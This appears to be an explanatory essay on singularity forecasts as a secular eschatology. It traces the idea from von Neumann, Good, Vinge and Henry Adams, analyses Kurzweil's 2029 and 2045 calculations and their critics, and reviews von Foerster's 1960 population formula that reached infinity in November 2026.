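# The singularity as a secular eschatology: forecasts of a break in history and the case for trusting past trends

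## What is a singularity forecast, and why is it called an eschatology?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually because of artificial intelligence, becomes so fast or deep that ordinary human history is no longer a guide to what follows. A singularity forecast puts a date on that point. The best-known forecaster, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects it in the mid-2040s. Critics have compared such forecasts to eschatology, religious teaching about the end of the world.

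### Where the term comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or near which it grows without limit. The earliest known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a founder of game theory and the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on.

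That sentence is the only record of the remark, and it mentions neither a date nor a thinking machine. Ulam put other remarks of von Neumann's on the same page in quotation marks but not this one, so the wording may be Ulam's own. On the next page he says that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation means extending a function beyond the region where its values are known, and singularities are the obstacles to doing so. The method had a mixed record. By Ulam's account, von Neumann guessed most of the course of the Second World War correctly, then expected another calamity almost at once, which did not come.

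The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea of a singularity. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outperforms the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

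Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave "singularity" its present sense. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his first use of the idea in print. He made the idea famous ten years later with a talk for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). In it he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, through computers, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making this sort of claim for thirty years. To keep his own deadline from moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

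He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Once the event arrives, however, "our models must be discarded", presumably including the hardware trend.

### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

This kind of extrapolation is older than the term "singularity". In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his memoirs, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) measured the progress of society by the useful power the world got from coal, which had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He tried the same rate on steamships. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean behind 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he found accurate enough. He then extended the rate forward and concluded that any American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

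In an essay dated 1 January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams tried a different law. He supposed that thought passes through phases, as water passes from ice to liquid to steam, and that each phase lasts the square root of the previous one's length in years. He put the religious phase at about 90,000 years and the mechanical phase at 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase actually lasted a century longer, the same calculation would end in about 2025.

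The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Adams as a forerunner of the singularity movement but give only his later date, 2025, which makes him look more prescient than he was. His main answer was 1921. He offered it lightly and left physicists to supply better values.

The rule was a weak basis for a forecast anyway, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If the phases are counted in months instead of years, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600 months, the electric phase 60, and the ethereal phase fewer than eight. The limit of thought then falls in 1905, more than three years before Adams wrote the essay.

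Forecasts of a break in history still awkwardly combine the belief that the past offers little guidance with a reliance on past trends. In his 1904 chapter, Adams wrote that "History saw few lessons in the past that would be useful in the future", a view he had reached by extrapolating sixty years of coal statistics.

### What people mean by the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distinguished three schools of thought behind the term "singularity" in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

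The core claim of the school of accelerating change, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago. On this view, people who expect the next few decades to bring as much change as the last few expect too little. The school's strong claim is that the acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that these curves let us predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. This school relies on past trends more heavily than anyone else does, but it distrusts judging the pace of change by one's own lifetime.

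Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon", holds that minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the past. In its strong form, the prediction horizon, it holds that nobody can foresee anything after such minds arrive, because you would have to be as smart as they are to know what they would do. Past trends would then be useless for predicting what happens after their arrival, though they may still predict when it will come.

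The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Its core claim is that intelligence makes technology, which then makes more intelligence, in a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size until the process hits physical limits. The argument rests on this mechanism rather than on a trend line. If it is right, the old rates of progress would stop applying soon after the loop closes, because machines would be doing work that used to proceed at the speed of human thought.

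Yudkowsky points out that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. The event horizon school holds that no such prediction is possible, and the intelligence explosion school implies that progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve.

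### Kinds of growth

Writers on the singularity often use "exponential" to mean "very fast", which hides a difference that matters a great deal for dates.

Exponential growth, such as that of Adams's coal, has a constant doubling time. The quantity eventually becomes enormous, but it never reaches infinity at any date, and no point on the curve is special. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the best-known formula of this kind to world population in 1960, and it reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. A discontinuity is a jump far above a measure's past trend. Unlike a lasting change in the trend's slope, it need not alter the rate of growth afterwards.

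The table shows three invented quantities that all start at 1. The first doubles every 20 years. The second takes 20 years to double, then 10 years to double again, then 5, and so on. The third doubles every 20 years like the first, but also jumps tenfold once, in year 25.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Exponential with one discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
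| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 28 |
| 35 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 34 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 40 | 39 |
| 40 | 4.0 | no value | 40 |

The columns are almost the same for the first twenty years. An observer in year 20 with slightly noisy data could not tell which column described her world, yet the correct forecast for year 39 differs tenfold between them. By year 39 the second and third columns have nearly the same value again, although one is about to go to infinity and the other is growing as steadily as before.

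An exponential trend therefore cannot give the date of a singularity by itself. The forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and the date is no more reliable than that choice. A hyperbolic trend does give a date, the point at which its formula reaches infinity. But no real quantity reaches infinity, so growth must depart from the formula before then. The date does not establish whether anything dramatic will happen first.

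Good's explosion can look like the second column. If machines take 20 years to design their successors, the successors take 10 to design theirs, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the infinite series ends in 40 years. If the generations do not speed up, the explosion looks like the first column.

### Why "eschatology"?

Eschatology, from the Greek for "last", is the doctrine of how history ends and what follows. In Christian teaching it covers the return of Christ, the resurrection of the dead, the last judgement and the kingdom of God. A secular eschatology would leave out God but keep the outline, in which history heads towards a final event and a wholly different state comes after it.

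It is easy to see where the comparison comes from. Vinge wrote that the human era would end, that humanity might become extinct, and that in the best case immortality would be achievable in a universe full of "benevolent gods". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, an article from about 2014, describes his paper as a blend of science fiction and "secular prophecy" and the singularity itself as "the rapture for nerds". (The rapture, in the belief of some Protestants, is the moment when Christ takes the faithful up to heaven.)

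The article gives two reasons for the label beyond the imagery. The first is that eminent researchers had predicted human-level AI by dates that passed without it. In 1965 Herbert Simon said machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky said they would match human intelligence in three to eight years. The second is that believers relied on faith because they could not explain how faster computers would become minds. The first reason is still historically accurate. The second is weaker now, because it relied on the field producing only specialized programs, such as one for chess and another for quiz shows, whereas a single language model can now write verse, hold a conversation and write software.

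Critics who call the singularity a religious idea do not all object to the same thing. Fisher and Severini list half a dozen who accuse Kurzweil of religious argument, and they are provoked by his claim that the growth of order is the purpose of the universe and the singularity our "destiny". Good's argument doesn't depend on the universe having a purpose, and a person could accept it and be sorry that it was true. Yudkowsky had already mocked the charge of religion in 2007 by adding a fourth school of singularity thought, "Apocalyptism", for people who know none of the arguments and conclude that it is all "geek religion".

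### Forecast, projection and prophecy

A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated time, and anyone can check it afterwards. Good's sentence about the twentieth century is a forecast, and the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. One miss does not refute a probability of a little over a half, but it counts against the forecaster.

A projection is a calculation of what follows if a trend holds, so it can be wrong only in its arithmetic. Adams's remark about the year 2000 has this form, since it begins from "the rate of progress since 1800". A projection becomes a forecast only when somebody asserts that the trend will continue, and that assertion is the risky part.

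A prophet presents a future event as certain, without giving it a probability. The prophet also says what the event means for the whole of history and usually asks listeners to prepare for it.

A single text can combine prophecy, projection and forecast, as Vinge's essay does. The summary at its head makes a prophecy that shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives "the human era will be ended". In the body, he projects a hardware trend and gives a range of dates, saying only that he would be "surprised if" the event fell outside it. He also says that if he is wrong, hardware progress should level off in the early 2000s and nothing will ever "wake up". Retellings tend to leave those parts out. The Popular Science article turned "surprised if" into a deadline of 2030 "at the absolute latest".

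### Which history counts?

A forecast of a break in history raises the question of whether history is still evidence about that break, and if so, which history. Fisher and Severini divide the parties into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They argue that the two sides fundamentally disagree about how to read the history of technology, and that expertise in present-day systems cannot settle the dispute. That probably goes a little far, since we can measure how fast the systems improve and how many firms use them. But those measurements still have to be compared with something, and the two sides compare them with different parts of the past.

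Even Vinge, who said that our models must be discarded, reasoned from a past case. Asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he said he had only analogies to offer, and gave the rise of humankind among the animals as one. The case he chose was an event in evolution, while Kurzweil reasons from the long-run trend in computing.

Their opponents prefer to forecast from the history of general-purpose technologies. These are technologies, like electricity, that most of the economy comes to use, but that bring their benefits only after factories, skills and habits have changed around them. Inventions that looked revolutionary took decades to spread, and these writers expect much the same of AI.

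Forecasters compare a new case with a set of past cases, which they call its reference class. No one can directly observe which class AI belongs to. Someone who expects AI to spread as electricity did has to show that a technology that may come to improve itself belongs in the same class as one that never could. Vinge, who compares AI with the first humans, has to defend that comparison too.

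## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Ray Kurzweil took up forecasting to time his inventions. In *The Singularity*, published by Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, he explains that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready, even when their devices work. So he built mathematical models of how computers, communications, genetic scanning and other technologies improve, and later used them to forecast decades ahead. From these models, he came to expect a machine of human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

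Kurzweil (2005) sets out his full argument in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. A LessWrong reviewer, in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, complains that this is vaguer than the older meaning, the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence. The complaint is fair, since nobody can calculate the date of a vague event. Kurzweil gets his date from a separate calculation about the price of computing.

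### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil begins with the life of a single technology. It improves slowly while people learn how to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, so its progress over time traces an S-curve. One S-curve is a poor basis for a singularity because it flattens, but Kurzweil argues that the flattening builds pressure to find a new technology, which then improves faster than the last.

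His main example is computing, which has passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and faster, they turned to transistors. Each technology followed its own S-curve, but the line joining the curves, called the envelope, kept rising exponentially. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by about 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing, probably with carbon nanotubes, to take over.

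He extends this pattern to technology as a whole, which he says improves exponentially because each technology helps to build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Stating the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave computers as an example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they use computers that fill in many details of the next design.

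In the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil turns this into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, because better knowledge makes better computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers speed up learning. Together these give dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, so W grows exponentially. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially. That makes k grow exponentially, and W follows a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. This fits his reading of the record, in which computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote.

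The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on the second assumption, which means that twice the computing power produces knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know and whatever else research needs. Kurzweil considers his model conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. His critics mostly reject the second assumption in some form.

### Six epochs and a chart of key events

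Kurzweil applies the law to far more than computers. He divides all of history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and "The Universe Wakes Up", a title that invites a religious reading. He places us in the fourth epoch and says the singularity begins the fifth. In his account, each epoch builds on what the one before it produced, so change comes faster each time.

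Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of key events, such as the origin of life, the first mammals, agriculture, the printing press and the Internet. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

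The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled the data for a central version of this chart and later became one of its sharpest critics. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists 28 dated milestones. Life on Earth began about 4 billion years ago, and the first cells with nuclei came 1.9 billion years later. Agriculture began about 19,000 years ago, and the first cities followed some 8,000 years later. The industrial revolution began 223 years before 2000, and the age of electricity, cars and modern physics arrived 123 years later. In each case, the gap before the next milestone was roughly half the time remaining before the present.

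If the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time remaining until the present, infinitely many milestones fit in before that date. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date at which it ends depends largely on which year the chart's maker chose to call the present. A historian in 1900 could probably have drawn a similar line towards 1900, with the railway and the telegraph as recent milestones.

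To forecast future milestones, Modis assumed that all milestones were equally important, and he measured a milestone's importance by the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next one. Shorter waits then mean more change per milestone. An exponential curve fitted to the data predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year after that. An S-shaped curve fitted slightly better and predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. Modis warned that the exponential's end date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years. Even so, the exponential has failed as he fitted it. The language models of the 2020s might count as a milestone, but new milestones have not arrived every six days.

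He also acknowledged weaknesses in the data. Only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent of the others. One came without dates, which he filled in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's timeline had dates running from the Big Bang to the twentieth century, and the specialists who wrote most of the others favoured their own subjects.

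The most damaging objection is that people remember recent events better and think them more important. Someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook because it mattered as much as the Internet. Modis suspected that the whole exponential pattern could arise simply because people forget older events. More careful dating would not correct this bias in which events are chosen.

Modis's own forecasts have done badly too. He argued that a series of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also flattens, as happened when Italy built its railways in three waves. He calculated that by the time an S-curve has visibly fallen below the matching exponential, it has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling, so only about sevenfold growth remains. By fitting such curves, he came to expect that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent within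 ten years. By 2022 well over half of the world's people were online. All S-curves flatten eventually, but it is hard to predict from the early part of one how high it will go.

### From the computing power of a brain to 2029

Kurzweil arrived at both dates by comparing the computing power of a human brain with how much computing power money would buy. The chart of key events gives neither date.

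Kurzweil estimated the brain's power in calculations per second (cps) by taking a small region that researchers could imitate in software and scaling it up. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that matching the image processing of part of the retina would take a billion instructions per second. That tissue weighs about a fiftieth of a gram, and the brain is about 75,000 times heavier, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion). Lloyd Watts, who modelled human hearing, needed 10¹¹ cps to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions that do this contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum implied 10¹⁵.

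Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be safe. He thought that copying a particular person's mind, neuron by neuron, might take 10¹⁹. The estimates agree well, but they all assume that a brain region's computing power is proportional to its weight or number of neurons, and that results from software that processes sounds and detects edges also apply to thought.

In 2005, a personal computer provided a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil extended his chart of computing costs and found that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, one brain's worth, in 2025. The formula in his appendix gives 2023. He then moved the date up to about 2020, arguing that chips designed for a single task can be a thousand times more cost-effective and that most of the computing power on the Internet sits idle.

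Kurzweil allowed about a decade after suitable hardware became available for developing the software a mind would also need. He expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how its regions function, and copy their methods. That gives a date of about 2030, close to the 2029 he set for a computer that can pass for a person in conversation. The extra decade is the least certain step in the argument. Although he could point to rapid progress in brain scanning, the figure is a judgement about how long research will take, and price trends provide no evidence for it.

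### The calculation behind 2045

If each human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), ten billion people have 10²⁶ cps between them. Kurzweil expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, up from more than $100 billion in 2005. If $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, a year's spending will buy a billion times as much, or 10²⁶ cps, which is about the capacity of all living human brains.

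Kurzweil does not date the singularity to that moment, because equality would not profoundly expand human intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he says, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps, and a year's purchases will total 10³⁵ cps. He set the date at 2045 because that total is a billion times his estimate of 10²⁶ cps for all human intelligence today.

The multiplication is correct, but the price of computation is inconsistent with the rest of the book. In the appendix, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps in 2023, 10²¹ in 2037 and 10²⁶ only in 2049. Elsewhere in the chapter with the 2045 calculation, Kurzweil puts 10²⁶ at around 2050. Interpolating between the appendix's dates gives a little over 10²⁴ in 2045, which makes the ratio about 25 million instead of a billion. The calculation also requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to rise from 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, doubling about every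 five months. Even starting from 10²⁰, his more optimistic figure for the early 2030s, it would have to double about every eight months.

The double exponential log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11, where S is the cps that $1,000 buys in year Y, reproduces all three of the appendix's dates. The table uses this formula to show how far the date moves under other assumptions. It gives the year in which $1 trillion worth of new machines reaches a given multiple of the power of ten billion brains.

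| New machines compared with all human brains | Brain = 10¹⁴ cps | Brain = 10¹⁶ cps | Brain = 10¹⁹ cps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| A thousand times | 2029 | 2034 | 2042 |
| A million times | 2037 | 2042 | 2049 |
| A billion times | 2044 | 2049 | 2055 |
| A trillion times | 2051 | 2055 | 2061 |

Changing the brain estimate by a factor of 100,000 moves the date by 10 to 14 years. Kurzweil himself stressed how little the estimate affects the date. If it were a thousand times too low, he wrote, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and even a billionfold error would delay it by only 21 years. Spending matters even less, since ten times as much money brings the date forward by about two years.

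The choice of threshold matters more. With Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain, the date could be 2026 or 2055, depending on what multiple of human intelligence counts as a singularity. Kurzweil used a billion when he set the date, but a few pages earlier in the book, where he defends his brain estimate, he describes the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions".

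Nothing in the curve singles out a particular multiple, because a double exponential, like a plain exponential, never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's appendix shows that knowledge would become infinite on a definite date if it grew in proportion to its own square. He rejects that possibility because matter and energy are finite, and he puts the ultimate capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ cps. So 2045 is the year in which his curve crosses a threshold that he chose and could have set elsewhere.

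Kurzweil's popular illustrations are less careful. In one, twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000 takes only fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth takes seven. The historian Michael Bess objects, in *Appendix L* to one of his own books, that this soon becomes absurd if taken literally. If the periods keep halving, they add up to 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028.

The calculation depends on past trends continuing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) criticised earlier generations for expecting the future to be much like the present. Yet he expects the rate of improvement to follow its past curve for another four decades, undisturbed by wars, shortages or changes of policy, because, he argues, earlier shocks did little to it. Even the Great Depression, he says, was a fairly weak cycle on top of steady growth, and afterwards the economy returned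 to where it would have been anyway. He also disagrees with the strict version of Vinge's prediction horizon. He admits that we cannot easily see past the singularity, but thinks we can reason about what lies beyond it, as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole.

### Computing prices since 2005

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, appeared in 2024 and kept both dates. Honigmann's review in *The Spectator* gives figures for the trend behind those dates. A dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and now buys about 48 billion. That is a 4,000-fold improvement, or twelve doublings in about 19 years.

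The improvement is enormous but well below Kurzweil's forecast. At 48 billion per dollar, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹³ cps, roughly 1/200 of the 10¹⁶ he expected between 2020 and 2025. He believed that price-performance was already doubling every year and would double ever faster, but these figures imply a doubling time of about 19 months. Molecular computing has also not replaced the integrated circuit, which today's data centres still use.

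Without the second exponential, the calculation no longer gives 2045. If price-performance keeps doubling every 19 months, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in about 2036. A trillion dollars of new machines match all human brains in the early 2040s, but exceed them a billionfold only in the late 2080s. The date also becomes much more sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing capacity. A thousandfold error in that estimate moves the date by 16 years instead of eight, and a billionfold error moves it by 47 instead of 21. Two data points cannot fix a trend precisely, and the result depends on which chips and which kind of calculation one counts. But a modest error in the doubling time would not account for the forty-year difference.

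Modis does no better in this comparison. He argued that the trends Kurzweil relied on had only about tenfold growth left. If the pace was steady, computing per dollar has improved more than a hundredfold since he wrote that.

Kurzweil has kept both dates but has not always predicted the same increase in intelligence by 2045. In 2005 he predicted a billionfold increase, but in an interview with *The Observer* about the sequel he spoke of a millionfold one. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text from the University of Southern California, still quotes him on a billionfold increase by 2045, and on an AI that can do everything any human can by 2029. It also discusses his confidence in his record, which he scores at 86 per cent. If the 2045 date followed strictly from the calculation, a thousandfold change in the threshold would move it by several years.

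The 2029 forecast depends less on cheap computing, because a company can build a powerful system at great expense. According to research that Honigmann cites from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the field, AI improves a little more than fourfold each year. Price-performance that doubles every 19 months accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. The rest presumably comes from larger budgets and better methods, so Kurzweil could be right about 2029 even though his price forecast was wrong.

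### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the step from hardware to software in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that running existing programs faster would not produce a mind, so somebody would have to write much better ones. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they thought human-level software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They considered the scientific understanding unlikely to arrive by 2045 unless science sped up massively.

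Their reason was what they called the complexity brake. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes the central passage, which says that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Each discovery about the brain therefore makes the next one harder. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), on the blog The Dish, set this beside Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate, and the two directly contradict each other. In the terms of Kurzweil's appendix, knowledge does not grow in proportion to computing power if each further piece of knowledge takes more computing power than the last.

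Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. His main argument, which he had already used in the 2005 book, was that the genome is too small to specify a brain as complicated as Allen and Greaves suppose. The human genome compresses to only tens of millions of bytes. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, yet it repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. On this view, scientists need to understand the pattern and the rules for repeating it, but not the details of each connection.

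He had some evidence that this could work. The Texas researchers simulated more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections of the cerebellum and trained the simulation to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye, a standard experiment on people and animals. After they adjusted a number of settings, it learned and unlearned the association much as living subjects do. When they removed parts of the simulated network, the results resembled those from rabbits with brain damage.

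The genome argument does set an upper limit on how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but a design with a short description can still be very hard to work out. An adult's abilities also depend on learning since birth, which the genome does not contain. The cerebellum is an unusually favourable case for the argument because its wiring is so uniform.

Neither side foresaw how the software would be developed. Engineers built today's language models by training large artificial networks on enormous quantities of text, without figuring out how the brain works. That is closest to building intelligence from scratch, the option that gets the least attention in this dispute. Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware alone would not be enough, and their "complexity brake" may well have slowed the route through brain science. But it slowed progress in AI much less than they expected,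 because researchers found a route that needed much less understanding.

### Does cheaper computing mean more output?

The economist John Quiggin doubted that the consequences would be as large as Kurzweil's numbers suggest, even if Kurzweil was right about both prices and software. In his first reaction to the book, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he mocked its "nonsense to signal ratio" and was unimpressed by what biotechnology had delivered so far. Eight days later he published a fuller review, *Singularity draft review* (2005), which argues that cheaper computing need not raise output in proportion. He saw little need to change it when he reposted it as *Singularity review repost* (2012).

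The reason is demand. If a firm spends 2 per cent of its costs on computing and the price of computing halves, the firm saves 1 per cent. The next halving saves half a per cent, and the one after that a quarter. The total saving never exceeds 2 per cent unless the firm finds new uses for computing. It probably will, but people adopt the most valuable uses first, so each new use tends to be worth less than the last. A billion times more calculation may therefore be worth only a few times more to buyers.

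Modis makes a similar argument about the far future. He expects computing power to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10⁵⁰ cps, mostly because people will stop wanting more, just as they stopped asking for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators.

The record since 2005 supports Quiggin so far. Computing became about 4,000 times cheaper, and no large economy's output grew by anything like that factor. Kurzweil could reply that in Quiggin's argument computing remains one input among many, with people doing everything that computers can't. A machine that can do everything a person can do would replace labour, which is a far larger share of costs than 2 per cent, so the savings would be far larger too. The disagreement is about how much human work machines can take over and how quickly, which prices alone cannot settle.

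## What became of the singularity forecast for 13 November 2026?

Kurzweil had to choose the threshold that gives him 2045, whereas a hyperbolic formula itself determines the date when it goes to infinity. The date from the best-known such formula has now passed. In November 1960 *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had fitted a formula to about two thousand years of world population estimates, and it went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day about 8.3 billion people were alive. Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna to mark the date, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that many of them laughed.

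Yet for about thirty years the formula had predicted world population better than many professional demographers. The reasoning behind it also stayed in use after the formula failed. Economists have applied the same feedback to world output, and some writers on AI think machines could restart that feedback.

### How feedback produces a date

Let N be the number of people and a the growth rate per person, meaning births minus deaths. If a is constant, then dN/dt = aN and the population grows exponentially. For most animals a falls as numbers rise, because they compete for food and space, so fruit flies in a bottle multiply for a while and then level off. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population would be better at producing food and fending off disasters, so they let a rise with N:

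a = a₀N^(1/k), and therefore dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants that must be estimated from the data. In the simplest case, k = 1 and the equation becomes dN/dt = a₀N². The rate of change of 1/N is then −(dN/dt)/N² = −a₀, which is constant, so 1/N falls in a straight line over time. It reaches zero on a definite date, at which N becomes infinite.

For other values of k, the solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left before that date and K = (k/a₀)^k. The growth rate is k/τ, which rises without limit as τ approaches zero. The doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ, which is about half the time left when k is close to 1.

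The growth equation predicts a singularity only if the exponent on N is greater than 1. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, but even a slightly larger one gives a date, though it may be remote. Something growing at 3 per cent a year today would reach infinity in 33 years with an exponent of 2, in 67 years with 1.5, and in 333 years with 1.1.

### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

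Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted the curve's three constants to them. The fit gave a date of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and put the other two constants, K and k, at 1.79 × 10¹¹ and 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. Because k is so close to 1, the annual growth rate is roughly the population divided by 179 billion, so every extra 1.8 billion people add about one percentage point to it.

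The fraction 0.87 of a year is between 317 and 318 days, which gives 13 or 14 November. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, and in 2026 it fell on a Friday. With a margin of five and a half years either way, the choice of day was obviously a joke, though it matched the calculation.

The three of them claimed that, given the equation and the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have calculated the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they needed to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last data point.

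The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with modern estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023, and his results undermine the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth. He found that population followed one hyperbola until about 1693 and then switched to another roughly four times as steep. The earlier curve reaches its singularity in 3130, so an Elizabethan statistician with Yakovenko's data would have missed 2026 by about eleven centuries.

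Revised estimates of the ancient population also count against the 1960 formula, which gives about 95 million people for the year 1. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Johansen and Sornette (2001), puts the figure at about 300 million, with a doubling time of more than 1,600 years. So the formula fit two millennia of data well partly because the early figures were guesses that have since been revised. The fit has held up only for the period from about 1700.

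The 4 per cent is misleading for a different reason. It measures the extrapolation in calendar years, but the formula depends on the time left until doomsday, which halved fewer than five times between the year 1 and the 1950s. That time would have to halve infinitely many more times before doomsday, so nearly all of the curve, measured in halvings, lay beyond the data.

The formula also fails for the distant past, as the 1960 paper pointed out. It gives a plausible 200,000 people for a million years ago, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

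### A forecast, a projection or a joke?

The paper's headline was a projection that population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. But in the text, von Foerster and his students also made a forecast. They asserted with some confidence that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations, and that they could date doomsday to within about ten years.

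Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would fill the universe in 66 years, and was using the equation to draw attention to his general point that accelerating growth must end in trouble. He proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism modelled on a thermostat, to hold the population at a chosen level. This meant cutting the average family to a little over two children, for example by taxing larger families heavily.

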